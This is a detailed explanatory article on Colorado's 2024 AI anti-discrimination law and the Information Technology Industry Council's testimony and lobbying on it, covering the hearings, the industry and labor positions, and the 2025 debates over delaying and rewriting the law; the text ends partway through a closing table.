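# The Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado AI Act

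## The Colorado AI Act and the parties to the dispute

The Colorado AI Act was a state law on discrimination by artificial intelligence systems. Governor Jared Polis signed it as Senate Bill 24-205 on May 17, 2024. The legislature replaced it two years later, before its main duties had taken effect. The act covered businesses that build or use AI to help decide things like who gets a job, a loan or a home. *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a brief for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, called it the first US law to regulate high-risk AI comprehensively.

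Technology companies fought over the law largely through trade associations. One was the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a Washington-based group whose members include some of the largest AI and chip companies. ITI testified in Colorado in May 2025 and asked for amendments to a bill that would have revised the law.

### What the 2024 law required

The reach of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* depended on its definition of a "high-risk" AI system, which was one that made a "consequential decision" or was a "substantial factor" in making it. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident got education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. An AI output was a substantial factor if it assisted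 in the decision and could alter the outcome, so a system could be high-risk even where a person made the final choice. Spreadsheets, spell-checkers and many chatbots were not high-risk unless a business used them in a consequential decision.

The Act defined "algorithmic discrimination" as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their race, age, disability, sex or another protected characteristic. The word "impact" caused much of the later trouble. Rice and colleagues read the definition as covering both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group more than others. They also thought the word "unlawful" might mean that the sponsor wanted to apply existing civil rights law to AI rather than expand it.

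The act imposed duties on "developers", who build or substantially modify AI systems, and on "deployers", who use high-risk ones. Both had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination against consumers, as long as they knew of the risk or could reasonably have foreseen it. Rice and colleagues think this was probably not strict liability, so a company that had taken sensible precautions would not have been in breach just because a result was biased. A company that met the law's specific requirements, and any rules the attorney general added, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general could try to disprove.

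If a retailer with 400 employees bought software to rank job applicants, the software's developer had to give the retailer documentation of the system's foreseeable uses and known misuses, the type of data used to train it, its limitations, and the developer's testing for discrimination. The developer also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems it offered and how it managed their risks.

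The retailer itself needed a risk management program, which the attorney general could measure against a recognized framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, and again within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its discrimination risks and the steps taken against them, the data going in and out, and the monitoring after launch. A separate annual review had to check that the software was not discriminating. The law let the deployer choose the bias test. According to Rice and colleagues, civil society advocates objected that this might leave companies too much room to declare their own systems fair.

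Before the decision, the retailer had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system and for what purpose. If it turned an applicant down, it had to give the principal reasons, including how much the system had contributed to the decision, what kinds of data it had processed, and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible.

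A deployer that discovered algorithmic discrimination had at most 90 days to notify the attorney general. A developer had the same time to warn the attorney general and all known deployers after it found a problem through its own testing or received a credible report of one from a deployer. This went further than the Connecticut bill that served as Colorado's model. Industry strongly objected, arguing that developers are poorly placed to detect discrimination by their customers.

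The Act exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from the risk program, the impact assessment and the public website statement, provided they did not train the system on their own data and met some further conditions. These deployers still had to use reasonable care and give consumers the required notices. The Act treated insurers and banks already subject to comparable AI rules as compliant.

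Only the attorney general could enforce the law, and individuals had no right to sue under it. A company had a defense if it found and fixed a violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, told The Colorado Sun that he considered the enforcement provisions "very weak" and the small-business exemption far too broad, but he thought the bill was as good as he could have hoped for.

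### Revision from the first day

The bill passed on May 8, 2024, the last day of the session, by 28 votes to 7 in the Senate and 41 to 22 in the House. Its sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had worked with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney, on identical bills that other states could copy. Connecticut's bill died after the governor there threatened a veto, and Rodriguez had to drop his own or go ahead alone. The Polis administration wanted him to set up a task force instead, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The attorney general's office, by contrast, testified that the bill had too few guardrails.

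Polis signed the bill but attached a letter to legislators criticizing it. He wrote that he was signing "with reservations" and urged them to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect in February 2026, as quoted in Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He objected to a "complex compliance regime" for developers and deployers and to the prospect of a patchwork of state laws. He also argued that protecting consumers from AI discrimination "is better considered and applied by the federal government", in a passage that Denver7's *Colorado Gov. Polis signs AI bill, several others into law* quotes at length.

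Polis also objected to the law's central approach. He argued that anti-discrimination laws focus on intentional conduct, whereas this one worked by "regulating the results of AI systems use, regardless of intent". A hostile opinion column in Complete Colorado (2025) later quoted the line with approval. Polis asked the legislature to reconsider and focus on intentional discrimination. That would have been a major change, since a program that ranks applicants has no intent and a business may not know that its software is biased. Rice and colleagues noted that federal regulators, data scientists and civil rights advocates regard disparate impact as a necessary part of any rule against AI discrimination.

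Governor Polis told industry to use the time before 2026 to "fine tune the provisions", Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported. Within a week, on May 24, sixteen organizations sent him a joint letter, the American Financial Services Association's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). They complained that the bill had gone through the legislature in less than four weeks and that Colorado businesses had often had to look at amendments in Connecticut to learn what was coming in Colorado. They asked to take part in the talks on revision. The American Financial Services Association and TechNet, a national technology association, were among the signers, but ITI was not. Some 200 business leaders also wrote to Polis with their "collective concern", according to Colorado Politics (2024).

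On June 13, 2024, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez answered with a joint public letter that promised to revise the law before it took effect. They named these areas for change:

- narrowing the definition of AI systems to the most high-risk ones
- concentrating regulation on developers, and less on smaller companies that use AI inside ordinary third-party software
- replacing proactive disclosure with traditional enforcement, in which the attorney general investigates after the fact
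- making clear that a consumer's "right of appeal" means taking a complaint to the attorney general
- considering other measures to make the state welcoming to new technology, especially for early-stage companies

They also said they were open to delay, so that Colorado could align its law with other states' laws. Taken at face value, this was a promise to undo much of the statute. The law as signed let a rejected applicant appeal to the company that had made the decision. Under the June letter, this would become a complaint to a state official. Most of what the law required of developers was advance disclosure. Weiser was the law's only enforcer and Rodriguez its chief author, so their signatures carried at least as much weight as the governor's. When a trade association came to Denver in 2025 to ask for amendments, all three had therefore already offered them in principle, though it was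 unclear how much they would change.

### ITI and the associations it resembles

ITI is mainly a Washington lobby. It represents 80 companies, including chipmakers, leading AI labs, cloud providers and application developers, according to *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), which Flynn, an ITI senior vice president, gave to the US Senate's banking committee in June 2026. Members include Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Google is also a member. Many of these companies would have been developers under the Colorado law. As large employers, they could also have been deployers if they used AI in hiring.

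Flynn asked Congress for more money for the office that licenses technology exports, new trade agreements and a long-term renewal of the law on sharing cybersecurity information. Anthropic, a prominent ITI member that develops the Claude models, decided to leave in September 2026 because ITI was lobbying against three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). ITI also does some work in the states. *Information Technology Industry Council*, its profile at NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, mentions advocacy on how federal, state and local governments buy technology.

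In a letter on economic security, ITI (2025) called itself "consensus-driven" and said it spoke for its members collectively, not for any one company. This matters in Colorado because a member and its association can differ in public. Workday, a maker of human resources software, congratulated Polis on signing the law and called it "a critical first step". The Software Alliance, to which Workday belonged, complained that parts of the law did not reflect the different roles of businesses in the AI supply chain.

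That group is one of four easily confused with ITI. It now calls itself the Business Software Alliance, or BSA, and represents companies that sell software to other businesses. The member list attached to its recommendations on Senate Bill 205 included Adobe, Microsoft, Oracle and Salesforce.

TechNet is probably closest to ITI in outlook, but it is far more active in state capitals. It advertises a "50-state advocacy program" and has an office in Denver. Its regional director, Ruthie Barko, worked with the sponsors on amendments throughout the 2024 session and was one of the industry's main voices on the law afterwards. TechNet and BSA both signed a March 2026 letter to the president, which TechNet (2026) published.

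The Colorado Technology Association is the local group, with more than 300 technology companies in the state. In a letter to Polis just before he signed the bill, it warned that the definition of AI could describe all software. It added that consumers would appeal any decision they disliked "simply because it was adverse", according to The Colorado Sun. Press reports shorten its name to CTA, initials it shares with the Consumer Technology Association, a national group for the consumer electronics industry. The national group urged Polis to reject the bill in 2024.

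### What a witness's position means

Every Colorado bill gets a public hearing before a committee of 5 to 13 legislators. *Public Participation in Legislative Process* (Burger, 2026), a guide from the legislature's nonpartisan staff, advises witnesses to plan to speak for less than three minutes. The committee can then recommend the bill, send it to another committee or postpone it indefinitely, which kills it.

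The written summary of a hearing gives each witness's name, organization and position, which may be "support," "oppose," "amend" or "neutral." A witness who testifies "to amend" asks for changes without going on record for or against the bill as a whole. A "neutral" witness takes no side but may still comment or supply information. Colorado General Assembly rules require people who testify remotely to state their position when they register, so the label is most likely the witness's own choice and not a clerk's reading of the testimony.

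A group's position applies to the bill before the committee, which may be quite different from existing law. The 2025 revision bill, Senate Bill 25-318, would have narrowed the 2024 law and eased its burdens. The Colorado Technology Association testified against that bill even though it had opposed the 2024 law. TechNet, ITI and the Colorado Bankers Association testified in favor of amending the bill, and the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state labor federation, was neutral, according to the Colorado General Assembly's hearing summary.

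The label "amend" also doesn't show whether a witness wanted the bill to be stronger or weaker. Lobbyists' filings on the 2024 bill, collected in FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, list both the American Civil Liberties Union of Colorado and the home security company ADT as "amending", though they probably wanted different amendments. These filings are separate from testimony and have their own label, "monitoring", which the Colorado Secretary of State (2019) defines as the status of a lobbyist who is neither communicating support or opposition nor trying to influence officials on the bill at that time. Amazon, an ITI member, had a lobbyist with that status in 2024.

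### Main dates

- **May 17, 2024:** Polis signs Senate Bill 24-205, with its main duties due to begin on February 1, 2026.
- **May 5, 2025:** A Senate committee postpones Senate Bill 25-318 indefinitely, a week after its introduction, as listed in Colorado Capitol Watch's *Bill Detail*.
- **August 2025:** The legislature, in special session, passes Senate Bill 25B-004, which delays the start to June 30, 2026.
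- **May 2026:** Polis signs the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, as reported in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*.
- **January 1, 2027:** The replacement law takes effect.

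## What ITI said and did about the law

ITI's known record on the Colorado AI Act comes from May 5, 2025, when Nathan Trail testified for the association before the Colorado Senate's Business, Labor and Technology Committee and a lobbying firm registered on its behalf. Both concerned Senate Bill 25-318, a bill to revise the 2024 law, and in both ITI said it wanted to amend the bill. ITI's other known statements on AI law are general and mostly addressed to Congress.

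### The testimony of May 5, 2025

Senator Rodriguez introduced his bill at 11:23 that morning, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). He also handed out a "strike below" amendment, which in Colorado replaces the body of a bill with new text. The first panel then testified against the bill. Four of its five witnesses spoke for the Colorado Technology Association and one for the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce.

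Trail was on the second panel, which began at 11:49, with witnesses from TechNet, the Colorado AFL-CIO and the Colorado Bankers Association. The committee recessed at 12:07, so the four had about 18 minutes, including any questions.

Legislative staff recorded Trail's position but not his argument, which would be on the audio recording of the hearing. Their summary has no written testimony attached, only two amendments offered by senators.

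It is also unclear which text Trail wanted to change. Rodriguez had just distributed a replacement for the whole bill, so Trail may have meant the version introduced a week earlier, the new one, or both. According to Colorado Capitol Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025), the introduced version would have removed some duties and added others, such as a requirement that companies assess whether an AI system might violate labor or privacy law. ITI may have wanted deeper cuts or objected to the additions. This is a guess, but it probably didn't want a stricter bill, since many of its members would have had to comply with it.

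The label does separate ITI from the Colorado Technology Association. The state group asked the committee to reject the bill, while ITI and TechNet asked for changes and could still accept a revised version. The committee did not revise the bill. It rejected an amendment by Senator Mark Baisley 4 to 3, and less than a minute later it took up Rodriguez's own motion to kill the bill, which passed. The summary does not connect Baisley's amendment with any witness, so there is no basis for treating it as ITI's request.

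### The lobbying registration

ITI's lobbyists were Jenifer Brandeberry and Julie McKenna of Brandeberry McKenna Public Affairs. The filings in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) list the firm and both lobbyists as "amending" for ITI from May 5, the day of the hearing. Other technology interests had lobbyists on the bill earlier, including Google from April 28, the day Rodriguez introduced it, and TechNet from April 30. ITI may have brought the firm in specifically for the hearing, or settled its position only then.

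"Amending" was the usual position for technology companies and their associations, including Google, Amazon, Salesforce, Intuit, TechNet and the Consumer Technology Association. BSA and IBM were only monitoring the bill, and T-Mobile opposed it. Hospitals, retailers and the county sheriffs' association also took the "amending" position.

The filings are also an imprecise guide to a group's position. The Denver Metro Chamber's lobbyists registered as amending the bill, but its witness testified against the bill. Verizon had one lobbyist registered as opposing the bill and an outside firm registered as amending it at the same time. ITI's registration, however, was consistent with its testimony.

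ITI's choice of lobbying firm isn't much help in determining its position either. Brandeberry McKenna also worked on the 2025 bill for the Denver Metro Chamber, the Consumer Technology Association and the Electronic Transactions Association. A year earlier, the firm opposed Senate Bill 24-205 for the chamber and the Consumer Technology Association while seeking amendments for Uber and the Colorado Hospital Association, according to filings listed by FastDemocracy. Its lobbyists represented each client's position, so their work for other clients is no evidence of ITI's.

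### Where ITI does not appear

ITI had no registered lobbyist on the original bill in 2024, although Amazon and Google did. It was also absent on several other occasions when technology groups took a position. The table compares ITI with TechNet and the Colorado Technology Association.

| Occasion | ITI | TechNet | Colorado Technology Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| House hearing on Senate Bill 24-205, May 4, 2024 | Not a witness | To amend | To amend |
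| Joint industry letter to Polis, May 24, 2024 | Not a signer | Signer | Not a signer |
| Joint draft of amendments to the law, December 20, 2024 | Not an author | Author | Author |
| Senate hearing on Senate Bill 25-318, May 5, 2025 | To amend | To amend | Against |
| Senate hearing on Senate Bill 25B-004, August 21, 2025 | Not a witness | To amend | To amend |
| Senate hearing on Senate Bill 26-189, May 5, 2026 | Not a witness | Not a witness | In support |

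The positions taken at the 2024 hearing come from the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB24-205* (2024). The names of the letter's signers come from the copy published by AFSA (2024), the financial services association.

ITI did not write the December 2024 draft, although it is the easiest of these to mistake for ITI's position. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, goes through the statute and proposes new wording, starting with the definition of algorithmic discrimination. ITI may well have agreed with much of it. Five months after the draft, TechNet's Ruthie Barko sat on the same panel as Trail, and both asked for amendments, but TechNet's requests are not evidence of what Trail requested.

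By August 2025, many more people had joined the debate. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) names 45 witnesses, of whom 26 supported the bill and 14 wanted to amend it. Besides TechNet, two national technology associations took part. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked for amendments, and NetChoice testified against the bill. Both also signed a letter dated the same day from a coalition of mostly free-market groups, which asked for a pause (Caldara, Chilson and colleagues, 2025). ITI was not among the letter's first eleven signers or the lobbying clients listed in FastDemocracy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). That list dates from the first days of the special session, and more clients could have registered later.

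The hearing on the 2026 replacement law took place exactly a year after Trail's testimony. None of the 23 witnesses listed in the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) opposed the bill. ITI did not testify, and neither did TechNet, despite its earlier work on the law. A group can evidently care about a bill without testifying on it, so ITI's absence does not show that it was indifferent, satisfied or opposed.

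A letter would be better evidence, such as the one BSA wrote to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee on April 24, 2024, the day the committee heard the original bill. There is no known ITI letter, press statement or blog post about the Colorado law, but one may exist in the written testimony attached to the hearings, the records of the House hearings in 2024 and 2026, or the comments the attorney general received in those years.

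### ITI's general position on AI law

ITI said more about what it wants from AI law in its national statements, though none of them is a position on Colorado and they predate most of the fight there. In its transparency principles, ITI (2022) described trust in AI as a "shared responsibility" of developers, industry and policymakers, an idea already in its 2021 global policy recommendations.

In September 2023, Rob Strayer, ITI's executive vice president of policy, testified at a hearing on transparency in AI held by a US Senate subcommittee on consumer protection (Strayer, 2023, *Written Testimony of Rob Strayer*). The chairman was John Hickenlooper, a senator from Colorado. That April, he and Marsha Blackburn, a senator from Tennessee, had asked ITI how companies were putting the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework into practice, and ITI had responded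 in writing. These were federal exchanges, and the hearing took place eight months before Polis signed the Colorado law, so neither should count as lobbying on that law.

Jason Oxman, ITI's president and chief executive, set out the association's main principles in a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office. He wrote that legislation should be based on risk, and that lawmakers should examine existing rules to identify the risks they fail to address. He also wrote that lawmakers should rely on internationally recognized standards.

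The Colorado law already followed the first principle in part, because it put its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A group with ITI's views would have had more reason to argue about which systems counted as high-risk than about whether to have the category. The breadth of the term "substantial factor" was an obvious point to argue, but there is no record that ITI raised it.

Oxman's second principle is harder to reconcile with the 2024 law. Civil rights law already prohibited many kinds of discrimination in hiring and lending, whether or not a company used software. By ITI's test, Colorado should first have shown where those laws fell short and then legislated to fill the gap. Supporters of the AI law could answer that a ban on discrimination is hard to enforce without a duty to disclose, because a rejected applicant may never learn that software played a part in the decision. That argument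 is consistent with ITI's principle if the gap is real, so we cannot infer from the principle whether ITI wanted Colorado to drop, narrow or keep the disclosure duties.

ITI's position on standards was fairly close to the Colorado law's, since the law recognized the federal framework that Hickenlooper had asked ITI about. ITI would have had little reason to attack that provision and some reason to defend it, because it let companies working in many states use one risk program in all of those states.

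### The AI Accountability Framework

ITI went into more detail in its 2024 AI Accountability Framework, a set of practices for companies that also covers frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose systems. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the framework assigns responsibilities to developers, deployers and "integrators", which build someone else's AI into their products or services. ITI presented the framework partly as a description of companies' existing practices and partly as a guide that policymakers could "build on".

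The third role matters because the Colorado law had only two, developer and deployer. Suppose a payroll company licenses a language model, builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to a retailer. The retailer is the deployer. The payroll company could be a developer under the Colorado definitions, because it built the ranking tool or substantially modified an AI system. It would then have to give the retailer documentation covering matters such as training data and known limitations, some of which only the language model's maker may know. With three roles, lawmakers could give each company duties that match what it knows and controls.

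This is probably the best clue to the kind of amendment ITI would favor, since it would affect so many of ITI's members. But ITI may have asked Colorado for a separate category of integrators, for clearer limits on who counts as a developer, or for neither.

The framework also promotes "auditability", by which ITI means that an organization keeps documentation of its risk assessments. Colorado's law required assessments too, but it also made companies report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general, which is a heavier duty than keeping records for a possible inspection. ITI's support for auditability therefore doesn't show whether it supported or opposed the reporting requirement.

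### State laws and federal preemption

ITI's clearest known statement about state AI laws came seven months after the Colorado hearing. On December 10, 2025, Oxman urged President Trump and Congress to adopt a "clear, preemptive national framework" for AI, according to MLex's *Information Technology Industry Council calls for state AI law preemption, US 'standard'* (2025). Preemption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Oxman argued that businesses of every size should be able to build and use AI responsibly without dealing with fifty sets of state rules.

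The White House took a similar position in an executive order that month. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the administration called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and warned that a patchwork of state laws could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. The order also directed officials to prepare recommendations for a federal law. It did not itself repeal Colorado's statute.

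Oxman's statement supports a firmer inference about Colorado than the Accountability Framework does. By December 2025, ITI wanted federal rules to replace state ones, and a broad federal law of that kind would probably have displaced much of the Colorado AI Act. How much would have depended on the exceptions Congress wrote, such as those for civil rights or consumer protection law.

Trail's testimony less clearly reflects that position. A trade association can prefer a single federal law and still try to make a state law easier to comply with while Congress debates. Polis had signed the Colorado act while arguing that the federal government should handle the problem. ITI may have held both views in May 2025, or it may have moved toward preemption later, as more states legislated and the White House began to support it.

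## The arguments for and against delay in 2025

In May 2025, ITI asked for changes to a bill. Many other parties to the dispute also wanted the 2024 law to start later, but ITI is not known to have asked for a delay. A delay gave everyone more time to argue about the law but did not change companies' duties under it, as an amendment could.

### The case for delay

Attorney General Weiser, the law's only enforcer, made the fullest case for delay. *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (Weiser, 2025) recommended a one-year delay unless legislators could fix the law in the two days left in their session. He thought they had passed the law too fast, with less time for feedback than they had allowed for the state's privacy act.

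He also argued that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, so duties on everyone who uses it would fall on organizations unprepared for them. He favored requiring deployers only to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, leaving impact assessments to developers, and exempting startups. He warned that policing so many deployers would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his office.

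Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) reports that state agencies disagreed about which of their own systems the law covered. The Judicial Department decided that the law applied to software that assigns risk scores to people on probation. It asked for seven full-time positions to comply and got half of one. This is better evidence that the definitions were unsettled than most of what the trade associations offered, because the agencies were not lobbying against the law.

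The argument about small firms is more mixed. The law already exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its costliest duties. But that exemption did not cover developers, so a five-person startup selling software to rank job applicants owed its customers the same kind of documentation as a large vendor.

Technology groups also stressed that Colorado was alone in adopting such a law. Brittany Morris Saunders, president of the Colorado Technology Association, told senators that other states had shelved similar bills or their governors had vetoed them. She asked for a delay until the end of 2026, according to The Colorado Sun's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), but Denver7 quoted her asking for "at least 2027". The Independence Institute, a free-market think tank in Denver, and 18 other organizations wanted a delay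 until August 2027, according to *Tech policy coalition urges pause, changes to Colorado AI law* in Complete Colorado, which the institute publishes.

The Consumer Technology Association's chief executive, Shapiro (2025), made a more practical argument in a letter to Polis on May 19. He pointed out that everyone expected the law to change, so without a delay, companies would spend the rest of the year preparing to comply with rules that might not last. This is a strong point, although the uncertainty came partly from the industry's own campaign to change the law, and a delay would prolong that uncertainty.

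In the same letter, Shapiro backed a proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, which Polis also supported. Both were leading advocates of taking time to improve Colorado's law, so their support for a measure that could have made it unenforceable gave opponents of delay some reason to doubt that improvement was the aim.

### The case against delay

Thirteen labor, consumer and civil rights groups, including the ACLU of Colorado, the Colorado AFL-CIO and Consumer Reports, signed a letter about the law in the fall of 2024, before the fight over the date began. The *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter* mainly argues against narrowing the law, but its premise also weighs against delay. That premise is that companies have good reasons to hide their use of software to judge people, because automated decisions are unpopular and disclosure invites scrutiny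 from regulators. If so, delaying the law gave companies more time to hide that use.

The groups pointed to New York City's ordinance on AI in hiring, which applied only to systems that effectively replaced human judgment or dominated the decision. An employer could therefore say that a manager had the final word and disclose nothing, and outsiders had no way to check. The groups cited a study that found companies had almost entirely ignored the ordinance. They blamed weak enforcement as well as the narrow definition, so the example doesn't show how much the definition alone mattered.

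The groups also denied that the 2024 law gave labor everything it wanted. They had opposed the original bill as too weak and regarded many provisions industry disliked as compromises. If legislators reopened the law, the groups would ask for an outright ban on discriminatory systems and a right for consumers to sue. Consumer Reports published a summary of these requests.

Representative Brianna Titone, the law's House sponsor, argued against moving the date. She said companies had already had a lot of time to prepare, and if legislators kept giving them more, "they're going to try to repeal the law" (The Sum & Substance, *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations*, 2025). Oduro, policy manager at the research institute Data & Society, took the same view after the August session, writing in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado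 Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (2025) that the delay gave industry one more legislative session to weaken the law or get rid of it.

Some opponents of delay accepted a later date for parts of the law. In August, consumer and labor groups supported a bill that would have postponed some consumer rights to May 2026 while rewriting the law. They objected mainly to a delay that came with nothing in return.

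### The hearing of May 5

As introduced on April 28, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. It would also have delayed developers' main remaining duties, and the start of enforcement, until January 1, 2027. Some small businesses would have had until 2029, according to *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery.

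The bill set roughly the date the technology associations wanted, but they disliked the rest of it. TechNet's Ruthie Barko objected that the meaning of "substantial factor" was still too vague and that companies would get only seven days to fix a violation. The president of the Colorado Bankers Association feared that banks would have to notify customers every time they blocked a suspicious card payment, because the bill exempted anti-fraud software only if it played no substantial part in a consequential decision.

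By the morning of the hearing, Rodriguez had largely given up on the rewrite. He told the committee he had realized a couple of weeks earlier that it was not reaching consensus. He now planned to replace its contents with only a delay of the 2024 law's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026. The "strike below" amendment he handed out probably contained this delay, though legislative staff did not describe its contents.

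After Saunders testified against the bill, Rodriguez asked her whether it was at least an improvement. She replied that she had asked her board the same question, and that if the board had thought the bill was better, the association "would have been in an amend position", The Colorado Sun reported.

Her answer shows that one technology association would have testified "to amend" only if it had preferred the bill to existing law. TechNet and ITI, which did testify to amend, may have used the same test.

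Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO complained that labor and consumer groups had given industry 90% of what it wanted, and that the technology companies could not agree among themselves on how they should be regulated. The 90% figure is a negotiator's estimate, but the bill's text supports her broader point that labor had accepted large cuts to the law.

After the witnesses finished, Senator Baisley realized that Rodriguez was not going to move his amendment, and offered his own, L.014. It would have delayed the law to January 1, 2027, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. It would probably have made no other change, since the introduced bill already used that date.

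The amendment failed on party lines. According to the Colorado General Assembly record, Baisley, Liston and Pelton voted for it, and Rodriguez, Danielson, Jodeh and Wallace voted against. Rodriguez then moved to postpone his own bill indefinitely. The motion passed 5 to 2, with Liston joining the four Democrats. Rodriguez said afterwards that neither side had been happy with the bill.

The decision appeared to surprise Polis. Later that day he and five other officials wrote to the legislature, asking for a delay until January 2027 so that consumer advocates, businesses and other states could work out a framework together. MLex's *Colorado AG, governor, Denver mayor, federal lawmakers urge delaying AI Act* (2025) lists the others as Weiser, Denver mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen. The committee had rejected the January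 2027 date by one vote a few hours earlier, and it was too late to revive the bill, which would have needed two votes in the full Senate that same day.

At about 10:30 p.m. on May 6, Representative William Lindstedt, a Democrat, made one more attempt in the House, trying to attach the January 2027 date to an unrelated bill about the attorney general's role in discovery requests. The bill needed preliminary approval by midnight, because the final vote had to be on a separate day and only one day was left. Titone talked for most of an hour. House leaders forced a vote, which Lindstedt won, but she and Representative Yara Zokaie could still offer another round of amendments. Titone was discussing the third of these when midnight came and the bill died.

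### The special session of August 2025

Polis called legislators back on August 21, mainly to close a budget gap of about $750 million, and put the AI law on the agenda. Rodriguez would have preferred to wait for the regular session in January. More than 100 companies and organizations hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on his bill, according to an Axios count that Simon cites in *Colorado’s AI Act*.

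Legislators introduced four bills on the law, and two became the main rivals. Rodriguez's Senate Bill 4 would have replaced the 2024 law with disclosure duties. A deployer that turned someone down for a job or insurance would have had 30 days to list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced the decision. Saunders called this technically infeasible. Nina DiSalvo of Towards Justice, a workers' rights group, said there could be no transparency without such explanations.

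House Bill 1008, by Lindstedt and Michael Carter, would have required much less. Deployers would have had to name the AI system and its developer, and tell people when they were dealing with a machine. TechNet's Andrew Wood called it "a big step in the right direction", according to Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025), and two officials from the Polis administration also praised it. The AFL-CIO called it "a mirage of consumer protection", according to The Sum & Substance's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025).

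Both bills passed their first committees on August 21, Senate Bill 4 by 4 to 3 and House Bill 1008 by 8 to 5. At the Senate hearing, AARP, Consumer Reports, the ACLU of Colorado and the AFL-CIO supported Rodriguez's bill. TechNet, the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, the Colorado Technology Association and two state agencies that answered to Polis asked for amendments.

The Consumer Technology Association (2025) had written to Rodriguez the day before. It welcomed the removal of impact assessments but doubted that companies could comply with the list of 20 characteristics or the proposed rights to see and correct data. It asked him to pass a delay until at least 2027 instead.

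On August 22, a House committee amended House Bill 1008 so that it would only delay the law until October 2026, Wilson reported in *Amended AI bill proposes to delay implementation of 2024 law*. That left Senate Bill 4 as the main bill to rewrite the law, and by the evening of August 24 its backers thought they had a deal. According to the Kiowa County Press, the deal would have simplified the disclosures, let consumers correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability.

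The deal fell apart by Monday morning, mainly over liability. Senate Bill 4 would have made developers and deployers "jointly and severally liable" when a deployer's use of a system broke the law. Under that rule, either party can be made to pay all the damages. If a retailer used a vendor's software and unlawfully rejected applicants, the vendor might have had to pay in full and then try to recover the retailer's share. Developers objected that they don't deal with the applicants. Supporters wanted to stop companies that build discriminatory systems from leaving their customers to pay for the harm.

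The official summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) shows that this joint liability was in the bill from the start, though press accounts describe it as a late addition, in an amendment that Rodriguez offered on Sunday night. The amendment more likely concerned the safe harbor, the conditions under which a company could escape that liability. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reported that the amendment would have removed the safe harbor, and Simon gives a similar account.

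The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez blamed large technology companies, telling the Senate that business, labor, educators and consumer advocates had come together but "big tech didn't like the bill because they don't like the liability". Opposition also came from the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, whose members are not mainly technology companies. It called the provision "harmful" and urged legislators to reject it, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025). In *BSA Opposes Proposed Amendment to CO AI Law* (2025), the Business Software Alliance's policy director objected that the amendment would extend the rules beyond AI to many other kinds of technology. ITI is not known to have taken part in these talks.

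On Monday, Rodriguez replaced the bill's entire text with a delay of the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. Titone took her name off the bill in protest. The Senate passed it 32 to 2 that day. The House passed it 48 to 14 on Tuesday, with Democrats casting all but two of the "no" votes. The Senate's final vote on Tuesday was 29 to 3, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Polis signed the bill on August 28.

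The new start date of June 30 was earlier than almost any that the advocates of delay had named, but it gave legislators the whole 2026 session to agree on a new text. With a February 1 start, they would have had 18 days from the opening of the session.

| Party | Start date sought in 2025 | Position on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado Technology Association | End of 2026 or later | Against Senate Bill 25-318; to amend Senate Bill 4 |
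| Consumer Technology Association | 2027 or later | Wanted the law fixed; called the draft of Senate Bill 4 unworkable |
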